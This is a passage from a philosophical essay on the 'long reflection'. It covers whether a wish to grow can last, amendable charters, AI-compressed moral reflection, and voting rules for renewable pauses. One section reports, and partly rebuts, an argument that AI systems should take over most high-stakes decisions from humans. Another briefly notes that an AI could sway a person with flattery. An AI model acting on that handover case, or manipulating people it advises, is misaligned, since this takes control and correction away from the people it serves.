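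Suppose Ruth wrote down at twenty everything she hoped to learn. At thirty, after years of working on hospital wards, she cared a great deal about whether her patients died well, which was not on the list. That concern later gave her aims she would not have understood at thirty. If she had wanted only the items on her list, she could have finished it and been satisfied. But if she wanted to grow, by the time she finished she would have had a new list, written with the understanding she had gained since. The wish to grow is open-ended because it is always a wish for the next thing, whatever that turns out to be.

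Callard's account doesn't show that people always have something further to aspire to. Her student may come to love music and stop there. The philosopher Stanley Cavell goes further in *Conditions Handsome and Unhandsome* (1990), which borrows Ralph Waldo Emerson's phrase "unattained but attainable self". In Cavell's view, a person can always become another self just beyond the one she has reached, and the series doesn't end in a perfect self. This is more an ideal of how to live than a finding about how people do live, since some people seem to become who they are by forty and stay that way happily.

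Even people who never tire of growing may run out of time or capacity. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that technology could change this. By a posthuman he means someone whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed anything a present human could reach without new technology. He asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday. They are stronger than ever, have invented art forms to suit their new senses, and listen to music that surpasses Mozart as Mozart surpasses bad background music. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for many people now alive. If he is right, much of what Ruth could come to value is beyond what any present human can appreciate, and she might go on growing for far longer than eighty years.

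### Whether the wish could run out

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person's reasons for living would eventually run out. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 years old. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. Everything now bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams distinguishes between two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive. For example, Ruth would like a decent dinner on Thursday if she is going to be alive then. Categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive. According to Williams, a person who no longer has any categorical desires has no reason to continue living.

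He also sets two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. The person who lives it has to be the same person who wants it now, and the life has to be suitably related to the aims that person has now. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a woman of that character and mean something to her has already happened, and she is bored. If her character keeps changing, she may always have fresh desires, but it becomes unclear why the original Elina should care about satisfying them.

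Ruth's wish to grow avoids the boredom, since she wants her character to change, but it raises the other difficulty. She might answer that one of her present aims is to become whoever her growth makes her, so a much-changed future self fulfils something she wants now. That answer is reasonable as long as she can imagine endorsing the steps. It becomes weaker once her future self is as remote as the successors whose wishes Yudkowsky could not understand.

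John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agreed that there are some pleasures people may not want to repeat. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can overcome her fear of heights, for example, may not want to do it again. But other pleasures are repeatable, like good food, music, sex and prayer, and a person who spaces them out sensibly may never tire of them. Fischer also pointed out that people already look forward to futures in which their characters will have changed. They care how the change comes about, and an endless life could include the kinds of change they accept in an ordinary one.

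Fischer's point about repeatable pleasures is a good answer to the claim that an endless life must be boring, but it doesn't show that a person would keep growing. Ruth could enjoy the same string quartets for a thousand years and learn nothing new from them. His point about changes of character matters more here, and it seems right for at least the first few centuries. Nobody has the evidence to settle what would happen after that.

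Williams also considered a life devoted to intellectual inquiry, which is close to what a long reflection would involve. He thought it unreasonable to expect inquiry to stay as fulfilling if it were the only thing a person could do. This objection is weaker if people spend ten thousand years living varied lives that include some philosophy, rather than doing philosophy full-time.

Unlike Elina, a society keeps gaining new members. A child born in the 342nd year of a long reflection has heard none of the arguments and wants many things. So a society may never run out of categorical desires, even though each of its members might. But this helps Ruth only if she wants growth to continue in the world, and not just in herself.

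If people are unsure whether the wish will last, they have a reason to avoid committing to endless life or endless growth. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* suggested that people aim for 10,000 years of life and use that time to decide whether they want the next million.

### From growing to leaving things open

Suppose Ruth now reasons that she wants to keep growing for as long as she lives, so nothing should be settled yet. She could have said the same thing at twenty-five about getting married or becoming a nurse. She settled both, and much of her later growth came from those decisions. Thirty years of comparing careers would have taught her very little about sitting with a dying patient. Callard's student likewise has to take the class. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* makes a similar argument about whole societies. It recommends reflecting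 alongside economic growth and settlement instead of before them, because people learn to think carefully by working on practical problems, where careless thinking has consequences.

So Ruth has to ask whether each decision would get in the way of her growth. Marriage usually doesn't, partly because people can leave it. Nobody could leave the charter, so each of its clauses needs checking.

Some clauses would close off growth. If the charter allowed settlers to engineer children who could never doubt what their parents told them, those children could not revise their values at all. A clause forbidding schools to teach the history of other planets would do some of the same damage. Extinction closes off the growth of whoever dies out and also takes away something others might have learned to love. Other clauses, such as a permanent ban on torture, are harmless. The ban stops a would-be torturer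 from developing in his chosen direction, but Dewey's reply about the burglar applies to him as well.

A clause that requires animal farming forever is harder to classify. A settler living under it could read, argue and come to detest animal farming, and in one sense she would have grown. But she could not act on her new values, and for many people that is a frustrating, stunted kind of growth. Most permanent rules about how people must live are probably like this.

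Delay can also prevent growth. Ord thinks humanity should reflect carefully before genetically improving human biology or giving people the freedom to adopt new biological forms. These are the changes Bostrom wants. If the reflection takes three hundred years, Ruth will not live to 170. People who hope for this kind of growth therefore have a strong reason to want a shorter reflection, or one that lets volunteers experiment.

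The wish to grow therefore mostly supports lasting freedom to revise decisions rather than long deliberation before making them. Ruth could sign a charter next month if it let settlers amend any clause when, say, four-fifths of them agreed in two votes twenty years apart. The charter would settle many questions without preventing anyone, including Ruth, from outgrowing it.

Ord's own proposals come close to this. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord suggests that humanity adopt a principle of preserving its options. He notes that some options, such as deliberately causing our own extinction, would destroy all the others. Humanity could delay these, he says, or require a large supermajority for them, as constitutions do for amendments.

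Even a freely amendable charter makes the rule that protects amendment permanent, or nearly so. MacAskill argues, in a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes, that if lock-in is coming either way, we should prefer values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". An anti-realist can't defend these values as correct, but she can say that they leave room for most of what other people want, including things nobody has thought of wanting yet. They don't leave room for everything. *Reading List Preview* warns that people who reflect at length may lose sympathy for those who don't. A believer under Ruth's charter would be free to keep her faith and ignore the conversation, but she couldn't make sure her grandchildren did the same.

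Freedom to revise doesn't help with acts that nobody can undo, such as driving a species to extinction or sending a spacecraft too far to recall. With these, people do have to choose between acting and waiting. Ruth's wish to grow gives her a reason to wait only if the act would close off growth. Otherwise, her reason to wait has to come from fear of making a mistake.

### Why a reflecting society would stop

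In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) raised a difficulty for anyone who expects a long reflection to end. He doubted that humanity could sustain such a project at all, but asked, if it could philosophize together for 10,000 years, "why would we ever want to stop?" (quoted in Overcoming Bias).

A realist can answer that people would stop reflecting when they had found the truth, and an anti-realist who wants to decide well can say they would stop once they were ready to decide. Stocker might reply that after 10,000 years nobody alive would remember any other way of life, and Robin Hanson worries that people would come to see a static world as ideal. That is a real danger if the reflection means holding everything else still, because people who had never known settlers to leave the Earth might well assume that humans just stay there.

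Someone who wants to grow has no reason to stop growing, so she can accept Stocker's point. She also has no reason to postpone every decision until she has finished. Stocker's question is hardest for people who want a process that never finishes and also want to ban irreversible steps until it does. Ord does not propose that. In his exchange with Dai, he described moral improvement as a messy process that has run for thousands of years through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. He wanted humanity to continue it and delay only radical choices, such as spreading through the galaxy. A society could lift its ban on sending out settlers after two hundred years and keep arguing about how to live for another ten thousand.

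## Whether AI could shorten reflection to months

So far, Ruth and everyone else have reflected at the speed of human thought. If AI systems did most of the thinking, people might have the results of a thousand years of reflection within a few years or even months, and Ruth could then vote soon without rushing her decision.

### The argument for compression

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, thinks it unwise to assume that a period of reflection must be long if superintelligent AI, which would far exceed the best humans at every kind of thinking, does much of the work. He now prefers viatopia, a broader idea than the long reflection and one with no built-in length, in which humanity reaches a better position before choosing its future. He defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible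 outcome, meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Such a society might have a very low risk of catastrophe, keep many futures open, and deliberate in ways that favour better arguments. A long reflection is one possible viatopia.

One commenter asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill granted that the idea is mainly a framework, but said it changes priorities. Someone who fixes visible problems one by one might rush to build AI that cures diseases, while someone aiming for viatopia would worry more about locking in a bad future. He also said anti-realists can replace "the correct moral view" with the view they would hold after idealized reflection. Ruth can therefore use the idea, but she still has to decide what kind of reflection counts.

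*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. The AI figure is so high because running a system of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the available computing power grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as humans do, its growth rate will largely determine how fast total research effort grows. The paper's model includes diminishing returns, both because ideas get harder to find and because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. On this model, total effort has to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. In the paper's conservative scenario it grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

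MacAskill's first proposal involved 100 trillion person-years of debate. The world has roughly ten million working researchers. If AI research effort matched theirs and then grew ten-million-fold, it could provide 100 trillion researcher-years in a single year. That year would come about a decade after AI caught up with human researchers in the conservative scenario, or about five years after at 25-fold annual growth. All the AI research effort in the world would have to go into ethics for that year, which is unlikely, but the calculation shows why people stopped expecting reflection to take millennia.

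*For A Deep Reflection* makes a more modest claim, that a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in a thousand. The name "Deep Reflection" emphasizes how thoroughly people think rather than how long they take. Jordan Arel, who commented on MacAskill's essay, uses the phrase for a state in which people have worked out how to reach a very good future and society is likely to act on what they found. By Arel's definition, a finished report from an AI would not be enough, because society would also have to be likely to act on it.

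The figure of weeks has the least support. Torges cites a note by Aldred, which says that people in unpublished discussions took seriously the possibility that reflection could take just weeks, with many very fast AIs doing most of the thinking. Aldred had no published argument to cite.

### Where speed helps less

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated technological progress, not moral progress. They expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, because researchers in those fields need few slow experiments. Humans are hard to speed up. If technology had advanced ten times faster in the twentieth century while people kept thinking at the same speed, they would have coped about as well as if they had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. So the faster progress that could shorten reflection could also force people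 to make major decisions before they have taken in what the AIs found.

AI also does best where it can check its progress. In 2026, OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026), which studies rapid AI progress, thinks extra computing power most easily produces results in fields such as mathematics, where a system can recognize a partial advance. A system reflecting on animal farming would not have a mathematical proof to check. In reply to MacAskill, Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that AI might make the disagreement worse. He thinks a solution may need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough that everyone accepts it.

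On an anti-realist view, Ruth needs only arguments that she would accept once she understood them, by standards she is content to use, even if other people disagree. But a very capable AI could also win her over quickly with flattery or clever wording, so if she were ready to vote after a month with it, that would be weak evidence that she had found such arguments.

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raised another problem, that people who think for a long time without testing their conclusions are likely to go wrong. If each step in an argument has a 99 per cent chance of being right, an argument of a hundred steps has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. AI systems can check one another's steps, but they can't observe how children raised under Ruth's charter turn out until people have raised children under it. The same reader doubted that AI could think creatively, but that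 doubt is much harder to sustain after the Navier–Stokes result.

### Learning and becoming

Torges thinks the compression argument conflates learning with becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about factual questions, while becoming means changing what one values and how one decides.

He expects AI to speed up learning enormously. Ruth could learn what chickens feel, as far as anyone can find out, without studying neuroscience for a decade. She could believe the AI, as she now believes a cardiologist. Understanding the answer would take her longer, but less time than today. Torges expects people to defer to AI on factual matters quite soon, because the systems will keep being right and people who defer will do better than those who don't. Some groups may refuse because they dislike what the systems discover.

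Becoming is different because a person can know where she would end up without having changed, as with Ruth's sealed envelope. Torges imagines an AI that simulates his future selves and reports the results. If he reflected more, he would want to fill the world with a particular crystalline structure. If he became a more whole person, he would give up his desire for revenge. If he thought more deeply, he would see that morality requires him to replace everything he loves with supercomputers running quadrillions of blissful minds. He may believe every report and still want revenge and not care about the crystals, because the change in values comes from going through the process, which he hasn't done.

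Similarly, if an AI had told Ruth at twenty that she would one day care a great deal about how strangers die, she might have believed it and even planned for it, but she would not yet have cared in the way she did after years on the wards. Torges connects this to the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative choices, in which people can't fully know what an option would be like for them until it has changed them. Torges thinks that having the knowledge such a change brings is the same thing as having been changed.

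Even if all the simulations agreed, Torges would still have to decide whether to give that later self authority over him. He adds that the simulated people are arguably not him, so letting them decide would be like letting a wise friend decide.

### Predictions that Ruth can hear

Perhaps the AI could tell Ruth how she will vote instead of advising her. Torges replies that hearing the prediction may change her vote, so it is accurate only if she still votes that way afterwards.

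Suppose an AI tells Ruth how it predicts she will vote on whether to allow animal farming. If she will vote yes whatever it tells her, "yes" is the only accurate prediction. Either she would have voted yes anyway, or hearing a prediction pushed her into it, and in neither case has it helped her to reflect. If she will do the opposite of whatever she hears, the AI can't tell her anything true about her vote. If she will vote whichever way it predicts, either prediction would come true, so the AI would decide her vote by picking one. She could tell it how to pick, but then she would be making the choice herself again.

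The argument seems right, but it applies only to predictions of what Ruth will actually do. An AI could also tell her how she would vote if she reflected for ten years, and why. That report can be true whatever she does next, and if she finds the reasons convincing, she may save most of the ten years. Torges's other argument still applies if the reasons don't convince her. So the time an AI could save depends largely on how much of Ruth's reflection would consist of reasons she could understand now, and how much of experiences that would change which reasons convince her.

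Torges says that becoming has no shortcut and happens on the timescale of a human life, perhaps even of generations. This is less convincing than his claim that being told the endpoint doesn't change people. Some people have changed their diet permanently after one afternoon in a slaughterhouse. Torges himself thinks AI could help as a mentor, coach, friend or artist does, and good mentors often save their students years. An AI that knew Ruth well might suggest the three visits and two books that would affect her most. That could shorten her reflection from ten years to two, though probably not to an afternoon. She would also have to judge whether the AI's influence was good for her. Torges thinks she could do this only by looking at its methods and the quality of the relationship, not at where she ended up.

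### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should take over most high-stakes decisions and keep revising their values as they reflect. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a blogger who also wrote *For A Deep Reflection*. The essay's main argument is that AIs could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up when important decisions arrive in quick succession, whereas people have supported terrible institutions throughout history and seldom spend much time on ethics.

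The proposal has six conditions. People should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming against them. The AIs should be good at philosophy, perhaps as judged by professional philosophers, and willing to change their values instead of locking them in. Their preferences should otherwise be stable, and they should be intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. Finally, they should prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, before a period in which humans and AIs make the large decisions together. If the handover comes early, a legal process should allow humans to take power back.

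The essay discusses whether to hand over, not when. Its conditions would take time to meet, since a company can look well run for years before it fails. Even if the AIs then needed only a week to think about Ruth's charter, the whole process could take much longer than a few months.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with AIs as advisers, because giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play. The comparison works for factual questions and for working out how to get what people want, but it is weaker for deciding what to want. In chess, the rules define winning. If anti-realism is true, the only such standard for the charter is what Ruth and others care about.

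Another argument imagines a woman about to drink something poisoned, which she would refuse if she knew. She has a reason not to drink it, and the blogger argues that people likewise have reason to pursue now what they would pursue after reflecting. But the woman already wants to live, and learning about the poison helps her do that, whereas finding out that she would one day love crystals doesn't help her get anything she wants now, unless she also wants to pursue whatever her later self would want.

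Bentham's Bulldog has a better reply to the worry that the AIs' values would seem alien. Human values will change a lot over thousands of years anyway, unless someone locks them in, and they may shift towards whichever values spread fastest. So Ruth can't keep the distant future familiar by refusing to hand over to the AIs. She may still prefer that change come through her grandchildren, in steps each generation understands, but she has no guarantee that it will.

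The blogger also suggests that humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens everywhere else. Many people might accept that bargain, since they care most about what happens near home. It wouldn't satisfy Ruth, whose charter is about what settlers may do to people and animals on other planets.

### Handing over without moral facts

If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to act like a parliament of the moral views people would reach after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would then want the greatest total welfare, 30 per cent would see no reason to create extra happy people, and 20 per cent would count an extra life as good only above a certain level of welfare. The AIs would decide as though three parties held those shares of the seats. The blogger guesses that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of such a compromise.

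Somebody has to choose what counts as ideal reflection before the parliament's seats can be filled, and people disagree about that too. A believer who wants to keep his faith might find that the AI had given his seat to an imaginary version of him who lost that faith after reading a lot of philosophy. The parliament would then represent someone he had hoped not to become. An anti-realist who takes meta-preferences seriously should let the parliament represent him as he is, or as he would like to be.

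For other people, handing control to an AI may serve their meta-preferences better than keeping it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people often accept the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity and then do nothing about it. If Ruth wishes she were kinder, an AI that acts on that wish may represent her better than her habits do. But if her neighbour understands the arguments and has no wish to be moved by them, an AI that overrides him is acting on somebody else's values rather than correcting his mistake. It would need a different justification, such as the interests of the animals.

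### Whether Torges needs anti-realism

Torges points out that even if moral facts exist, a person who learns them may not care about them. Learning alone would be enough only if moral facts exist and anyone who grasps them is overwhelmingly motivated to follow them. On every other view, he says, at least some becoming is also needed. So a moral realist can accept that Ruth won't come to love justice just because an AI proves a theorem about it.

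But realism does make handing over easier to defend. If an AI had found the correct moral view, Ruth might have reason to vote for it while feeling nothing, just as she might take a medicine she hates. The realist could then settle the charter in months and let people's characters change later. An anti-realist has no correct view to put in the charter, so how fast people's values change matters more to her. Torges relies here on the claim that no way of idealizing a person is privileged. Without it, he would have shown only that AI can't quickly change what people care about, not that it can't quickly find out what they ought to do.

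### Three wishes at machine speed

If Ruth wants to decide well, AI could probably shorten her reflection by years, because her doubts about the animals and the charter's effects are mostly about things she could learn. An honest AI adviser could also show her where her views conflict and find the best case against each of them. She might still want her summer on the farm, but a year might be enough for her to decide well, or a few months if her doubts are purely factual.

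If she wants a wiser version of herself to vote for her, the AI could be even quicker once she has decided whom to trust. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* allows for a reflection period of months if people defer to AI, or thousands of years if they insist on reflecting for themselves. Torges concludes from this that people can choose the length, but can shorten it to months only by handing over almost everything. He doubts that they should, because they would have to live in the world they would want after thousands of years of reflection, and they probably wouldn't understand or care about that world now.

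If she wants to grow, a faster answer would help her no more than the sealed envelope did. AI could teach her things or invent medicines that give her more healthy years, but these would make her growth richer or longer, not quicker. But as with the charter she could amend, she may not need to finish growing before she votes.

### Lives lived faster

If a computer could run a human mind at a thousand times its usual speed, Ruth could live ten years in under four days. She would still have ten years of experience, so Torges could be right that becoming takes years of life but wrong that those must be calendar years.

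Whether ten years of reflection in a computer would give Ruth what she wants depends largely on whether she lives through them herself. If a copy does so while Ruth waits outside, Ruth gets a report from someone very like her but has not grown. Gloor, in a comment on Aldred's list, suggests that a person could hand authority to such a copy when its insights are too hard to put into words. That would serve Ruth's wish to defer, but not her wish to grow. Gloor also notes that copies may refuse to cooperate. A copy with ten years of its own memories might well object to working on Ruth's behalf.

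If Ruth herself enters the computer and comes out with the memories, the case is harder. The process that runs there may be her, or it may be another person who wrongly remembers being her. Philosophers disagree about which, and faster AI may not settle it. An anti-realist about value can also ask whether Ruth would regard those years as hers and be glad of them, as she is of her years as a nurse. Some people would, and others would find the idea horrible, so satisfying the wish to grow might take four days for one person and ten years for her neighbour.

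The years would also need other people in them. Ruth learned to care about dying patients by sitting with real ones. If the simulated patients are conscious, someone has created them to suffer and die for her education. If they aren't, there is no one there for her to care for, though people do learn from novels, whose characters aren't conscious. Her family could join her at the same speed, and then the marriage and the quarrels would be real. But a whole society would have to join the simulation for 10,000 years of shared life to pass in ten.

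For now, people who want to live through their own changes have to do so at ordinary speed, and they may not be free to take as long as they like. Torges himself expects people who defer quickly to do better than those who don't. MacAskill expects people to hand more decisions to AI over the years as they come to trust it, while a few companies decide what those systems are like. If Ruth's neighbours let their AIs vote in the first month and a majority passes the charter, she will have had one month to reflect, even if she wanted longer.

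## Setting the length by short, renewable periods

Ruth's neighbours might be willing to adopt the charter for a year instead of permanently. She could accept that and keep thinking. When the year ended, everyone could vote on whether to settle the matter or take another year, and nobody would have to guess at the start how long reflection should last.

MacAskill set out a plan of this kind in October 2025, in Forethought's essay on bootstrapping. He thinks a pause of centuries is politically impossible, but a one-month pause might be possible. The country that leads in AI could stop developing its most advanced systems for a month, without anyone else's agreement, and still be ahead at the end. During that month its leaders might realize they need another, and later a few more. His other example begins once AI matches human abilities and reliably does what people intend. The leading country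 invites representatives of every country to a convention and gives them a month to write a constitution covering who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

Deliberation would then take "as long, but only as long, as it needs to". On an anti-realist view, this need can only belong to the people involved, so it makes sense to keep asking them. They would also have more knowledge and better advice from AI when deciding on each extension than anyone has now. MacAskill hopes that reflection will get deeper as well as longer, because powerful people who reflect a little may notice how much they have never considered.

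### Lock-in escape velocity

The same process can work in favour of a dictator. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, use the 20 to prepare for 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Nobody has to plan for permanent rule at the outset, and the world may pass the point of no return long before anyone has the means to rule for ever.

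Jacob Watts, commenting on Forethought's essay, pointed out that leaders who want power go on wanting it, and each term gives them more means of getting the next, whereas people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue. They will go on to a second month only if, after the first, they are convinced that a second is worth having. Watts also noticed that a series of ever longer constitutions is a gradual form of lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and eventually perhaps for a generation.

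### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose the first month of reflection goes ahead, and each renewal after that passes with the same probability, *p*. The expected number of months is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, reflection lasts ten months on average. For reflection to last a thousand years on average, each monthly vote would need a 99.992 per cent chance of passing.

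Suppose each renewal doubles the term, so that people reflect for one month, then two, then four. If the chance of each renewal is *p*, the expected total in months is 1 + 2*p* + 4*p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 2*p*) when *p* is below one half. When *p* is one half or more, the expected total is infinite.

| Chance that each renewal passes | Expected total with one-month terms | Expected total with doubling terms |
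|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 months | 5 months |
| 45% | 1.8 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 2 months | infinite |
| 90% | 10 months | infinite |

The average can be infinite even if reflection usually ends soon. At 50 per cent, half of all such reflections would end after the first month, and a few enormously long ones would pull the average up. At 90 per cent, doubling the terms also makes the typical reflection much longer. The median is seven terms, which is seven months if the terms stay the same length and over ten years if they double. With doubling, reflection also has a one-in-four chance of lasting more than a thousand years. With one-month terms, its chance of lasting even ten years is about three in a million.

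These figures assume that people are as willing to grant another forty years as another month, and most people surely aren't. Suppose instead that people have a 10 per cent chance each month of becoming ready to stop, and that they then stay ready. Monthly votes would again end the reflection after ten months on average. With doubling terms, people would sometimes have to wait for the next vote, but the reflection would still end after about 14 months on average, so doubling would do little harm.

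The assumption of equal willingness fits MacAskill's dictators much better, since they use each term to prepare for a longer one. If they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power at the end of every term, they would certainly lose it eventually. But if they halved that chance each term, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it. The same would be true of a reflecting society in which habit made people half as likely to stop at each vote as at the one before. Ruth should therefore be wary of any plan under which the terms get longer and the renewals get easier.

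### Who decides on another term

People will want different amounts of time to reflect. If a hundred delegates vote every year on whether to keep reflecting on the charter, thirty might be satisfied after one year, thirty after ten and twenty after fifty, and the other twenty might never want to stop.

If a majority must approve each extension, the reflection ends after ten years, when only forty delegates still want more. If every delegate must approve, it ends after one year, although seventy want to continue. It lasts fifty years if four-fifths must agree to end it, and it never ends if any delegate can veto ending it. The delegates' wishes are the same in every case, so the voting rule can affect the length more than anything they learn while reflecting.

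Another drawback of a veto on extending is that it can end the reflection without a decision. If the temporary charter expires before the delegates agree on a replacement, settlers may do as they like.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a similar problem in March 2026. Its members had repeatedly extended a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloads. The ban was 28 years old, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The Office of the US Trade Representative reported in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members had agreed to extend the ban to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) traced the deadlock partly to the United States, which had first pushed for a permanent extension and would not accept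 the roughly two years that Brazil would allow. On either account, nearly everyone wanted some extension, but they got none because they disagreed about its length. A charter for other planets is a much bigger matter than a ban on tariffs, so its delegates might try harder to agree, but they would also have more to disagree about.

A less obvious weakness of majority voting is that a single extremely impatient member can make the whole group decide almost at once. Chan and Suen (2012) prove this in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, using a model in which a group must choose between two options while evidence about them keeps arriving. At each moment, every member votes for one of the options or abstains, and the group decides as soon as one option has enough votes.

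Suppose Ruth sits on a committee of three, where two votes are enough. Tom leans towards allowing animal farming, but would like to see more evidence. Carla wants to go home, and will vote for whichever side looks better when they vote. The evidence now slightly favours farming. Tom realizes that if it turns against farming next week, Carla may join Ruth and pass a ban on very little evidence. So he votes for farming now, Carla joins him, and the committee allows farming without the deliberation that Tom and Ruth both wanted.

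A supermajority rule prevents this, because one impatient member no longer decides the outcome. One extremely patient member can't hold everyone up either, unless the rule requires unanimity. A seven-member committee that needed five votes could still reach a decision with one member like Carla and another who never wanted to stop.

The model assumes that one option really is better in each possible state of the world, and that all members interpret the evidence in the same way. These assumptions are reasonable for questions about what chickens feel, but much less so for questions about what a settler owes a chicken. If people who hear the same argument change their views in opposite directions, more deliberation may not lead five of the seven to agree.

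Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, study a situation closer to a renewable charter. In each period, a large electorate chooses between an irreversible step, like leaving the European Union, and staying, which allows another vote later. The number of people who would gain from leaving in the short term varies from one period to the next. Even when it would be best for everyone never to leave, majority voting can lead to a quick exit. If a voter expects the others to leave soon anyway, her vote to stay gains her little time, so she may as well vote for whatever suits her today.

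Repeated votes also favour the irreversible side for a simpler reason, which is that it has to win only once. Suppose that each year there is a 30 per cent chance that a scandal or a bad harvest produces a majority for a permanent charter. The chance that the charter fails ten yearly votes in a row is then less than 3 per cent. Ruth may therefore want permanent clauses to need a large majority, even if she is happy for half the delegates to approve another temporary year. Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold for an irreversible step too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. The voters in their model have changing interests but don't learn or grow, so the result is about protecting a decision from passing moods and doesn't show how long reflection is worth having.

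They also consider making a vote to stay permanent if it wins by a large enough margin, and holding a new vote if it doesn't. This removes the worst outcomes, because voters can expect the question to eventually be settled without an exit. Under this rule, the delegates could reject a clause requiring animal farming by such a large margin that nobody could propose it again. Ruth would be glad to stop arguing against it every year, but she would have closed the question for people who might later have a good reason to reopen it.

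The delegates could also leave the timing to somebody else. Chan, Suen and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, find that every member of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity. For the charter, the hard part would be finding a chair whom both the believers and the animal-rights campaigners consider moderate.

### Reflecting at different speeds

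Perhaps the delegates need not all stop at the same time. Ruth's neighbour could decide after a year and get on with his life while she took thirty, as long as finishing early didn't give him more power over what happened to them both.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about how to arrange this by decoupling deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means working out what we want, learning, talking to one another and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. It pressures people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win, and to rely on AI systems before they trust them. One remedy is to pause the competition, but a pause would have to cover any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. Christiano suggests instead that people hand the competing over to AI systems that faithfully serve them. Ruth's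 AI would keep her safe and look after her share of the world's resources, and she would tell it what to do with them once she knew what she wanted.

Christiano doubts that the separation could ever be complete. Ruth learns from talking to people who disagree with her, but they can also use those conversations to manipulate her. If she avoids them for thirty years, she loses the chance to learn from them and may find it hard to deal with them afterwards. She and her neighbour also have reason to promise each other fair treatment while neither knows who will end up stronger. If they talk slowly while competition moves fast, one of them may become much stronger before they agree on anything, and they will have missed the chance to make that promise. Christiano suggests making a minimal agreement early and leaving the details for later. A one-month convention might be good at this, because it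 could protect people who want to think slowly without trying to settle what they are thinking about.

In the discussion of his essay, Christiano said he had imagined biological humans deliberating for ten or more years, perhaps a generation, but that even this might be unrealistic. His best single guess was that people would finish at different times over years or decades, protected by agreements made quickly at the start, though he thought something else would probably happen.

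Dai worried that removing competition might ruin deliberation, because people may have reasoned as well as they have only because competition forced them to. He argued that the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people hold beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check, because a community that reasons badly about facts tends to lose ground, but he saw little evidence that societies decline permanently. Dai granted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, though he thought the current decline was severe. He guessed that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano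 guessed a loss of about 10 per cent from easily avoidable failures and another 10 per cent from failures that are harder to avoid.

An anti-realist has to ask by whose standards that value would be lost. If Ruth stops being able to tell a good argument from a bad one, she is worse off by her own standards, because she wanted to examine her values properly. If a community's tastes drift and its members like where they end up, only its founders have lost anything. Renewable terms might reduce the first danger without one group having to conquer another, because someone who has to explain her conclusions every few years to people who reflected elsewhere will hear objections that her own friends have stopped making.

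Some decisions would still have to wait for everyone. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested combining a short pause with ways to block the steps that are hardest to reverse, such as launching von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. Ruth's neighbour could then settle his religion, his diet and the management of his farm whenever he liked, but he couldn't launch a probe. The delegates would have far fewer things to disagree about, but they would still need one of the voting rules to decide on launches, with the same drawbacks.

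### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole idea of a long reflection is a bad one, for reasons that go beyond how to vote.

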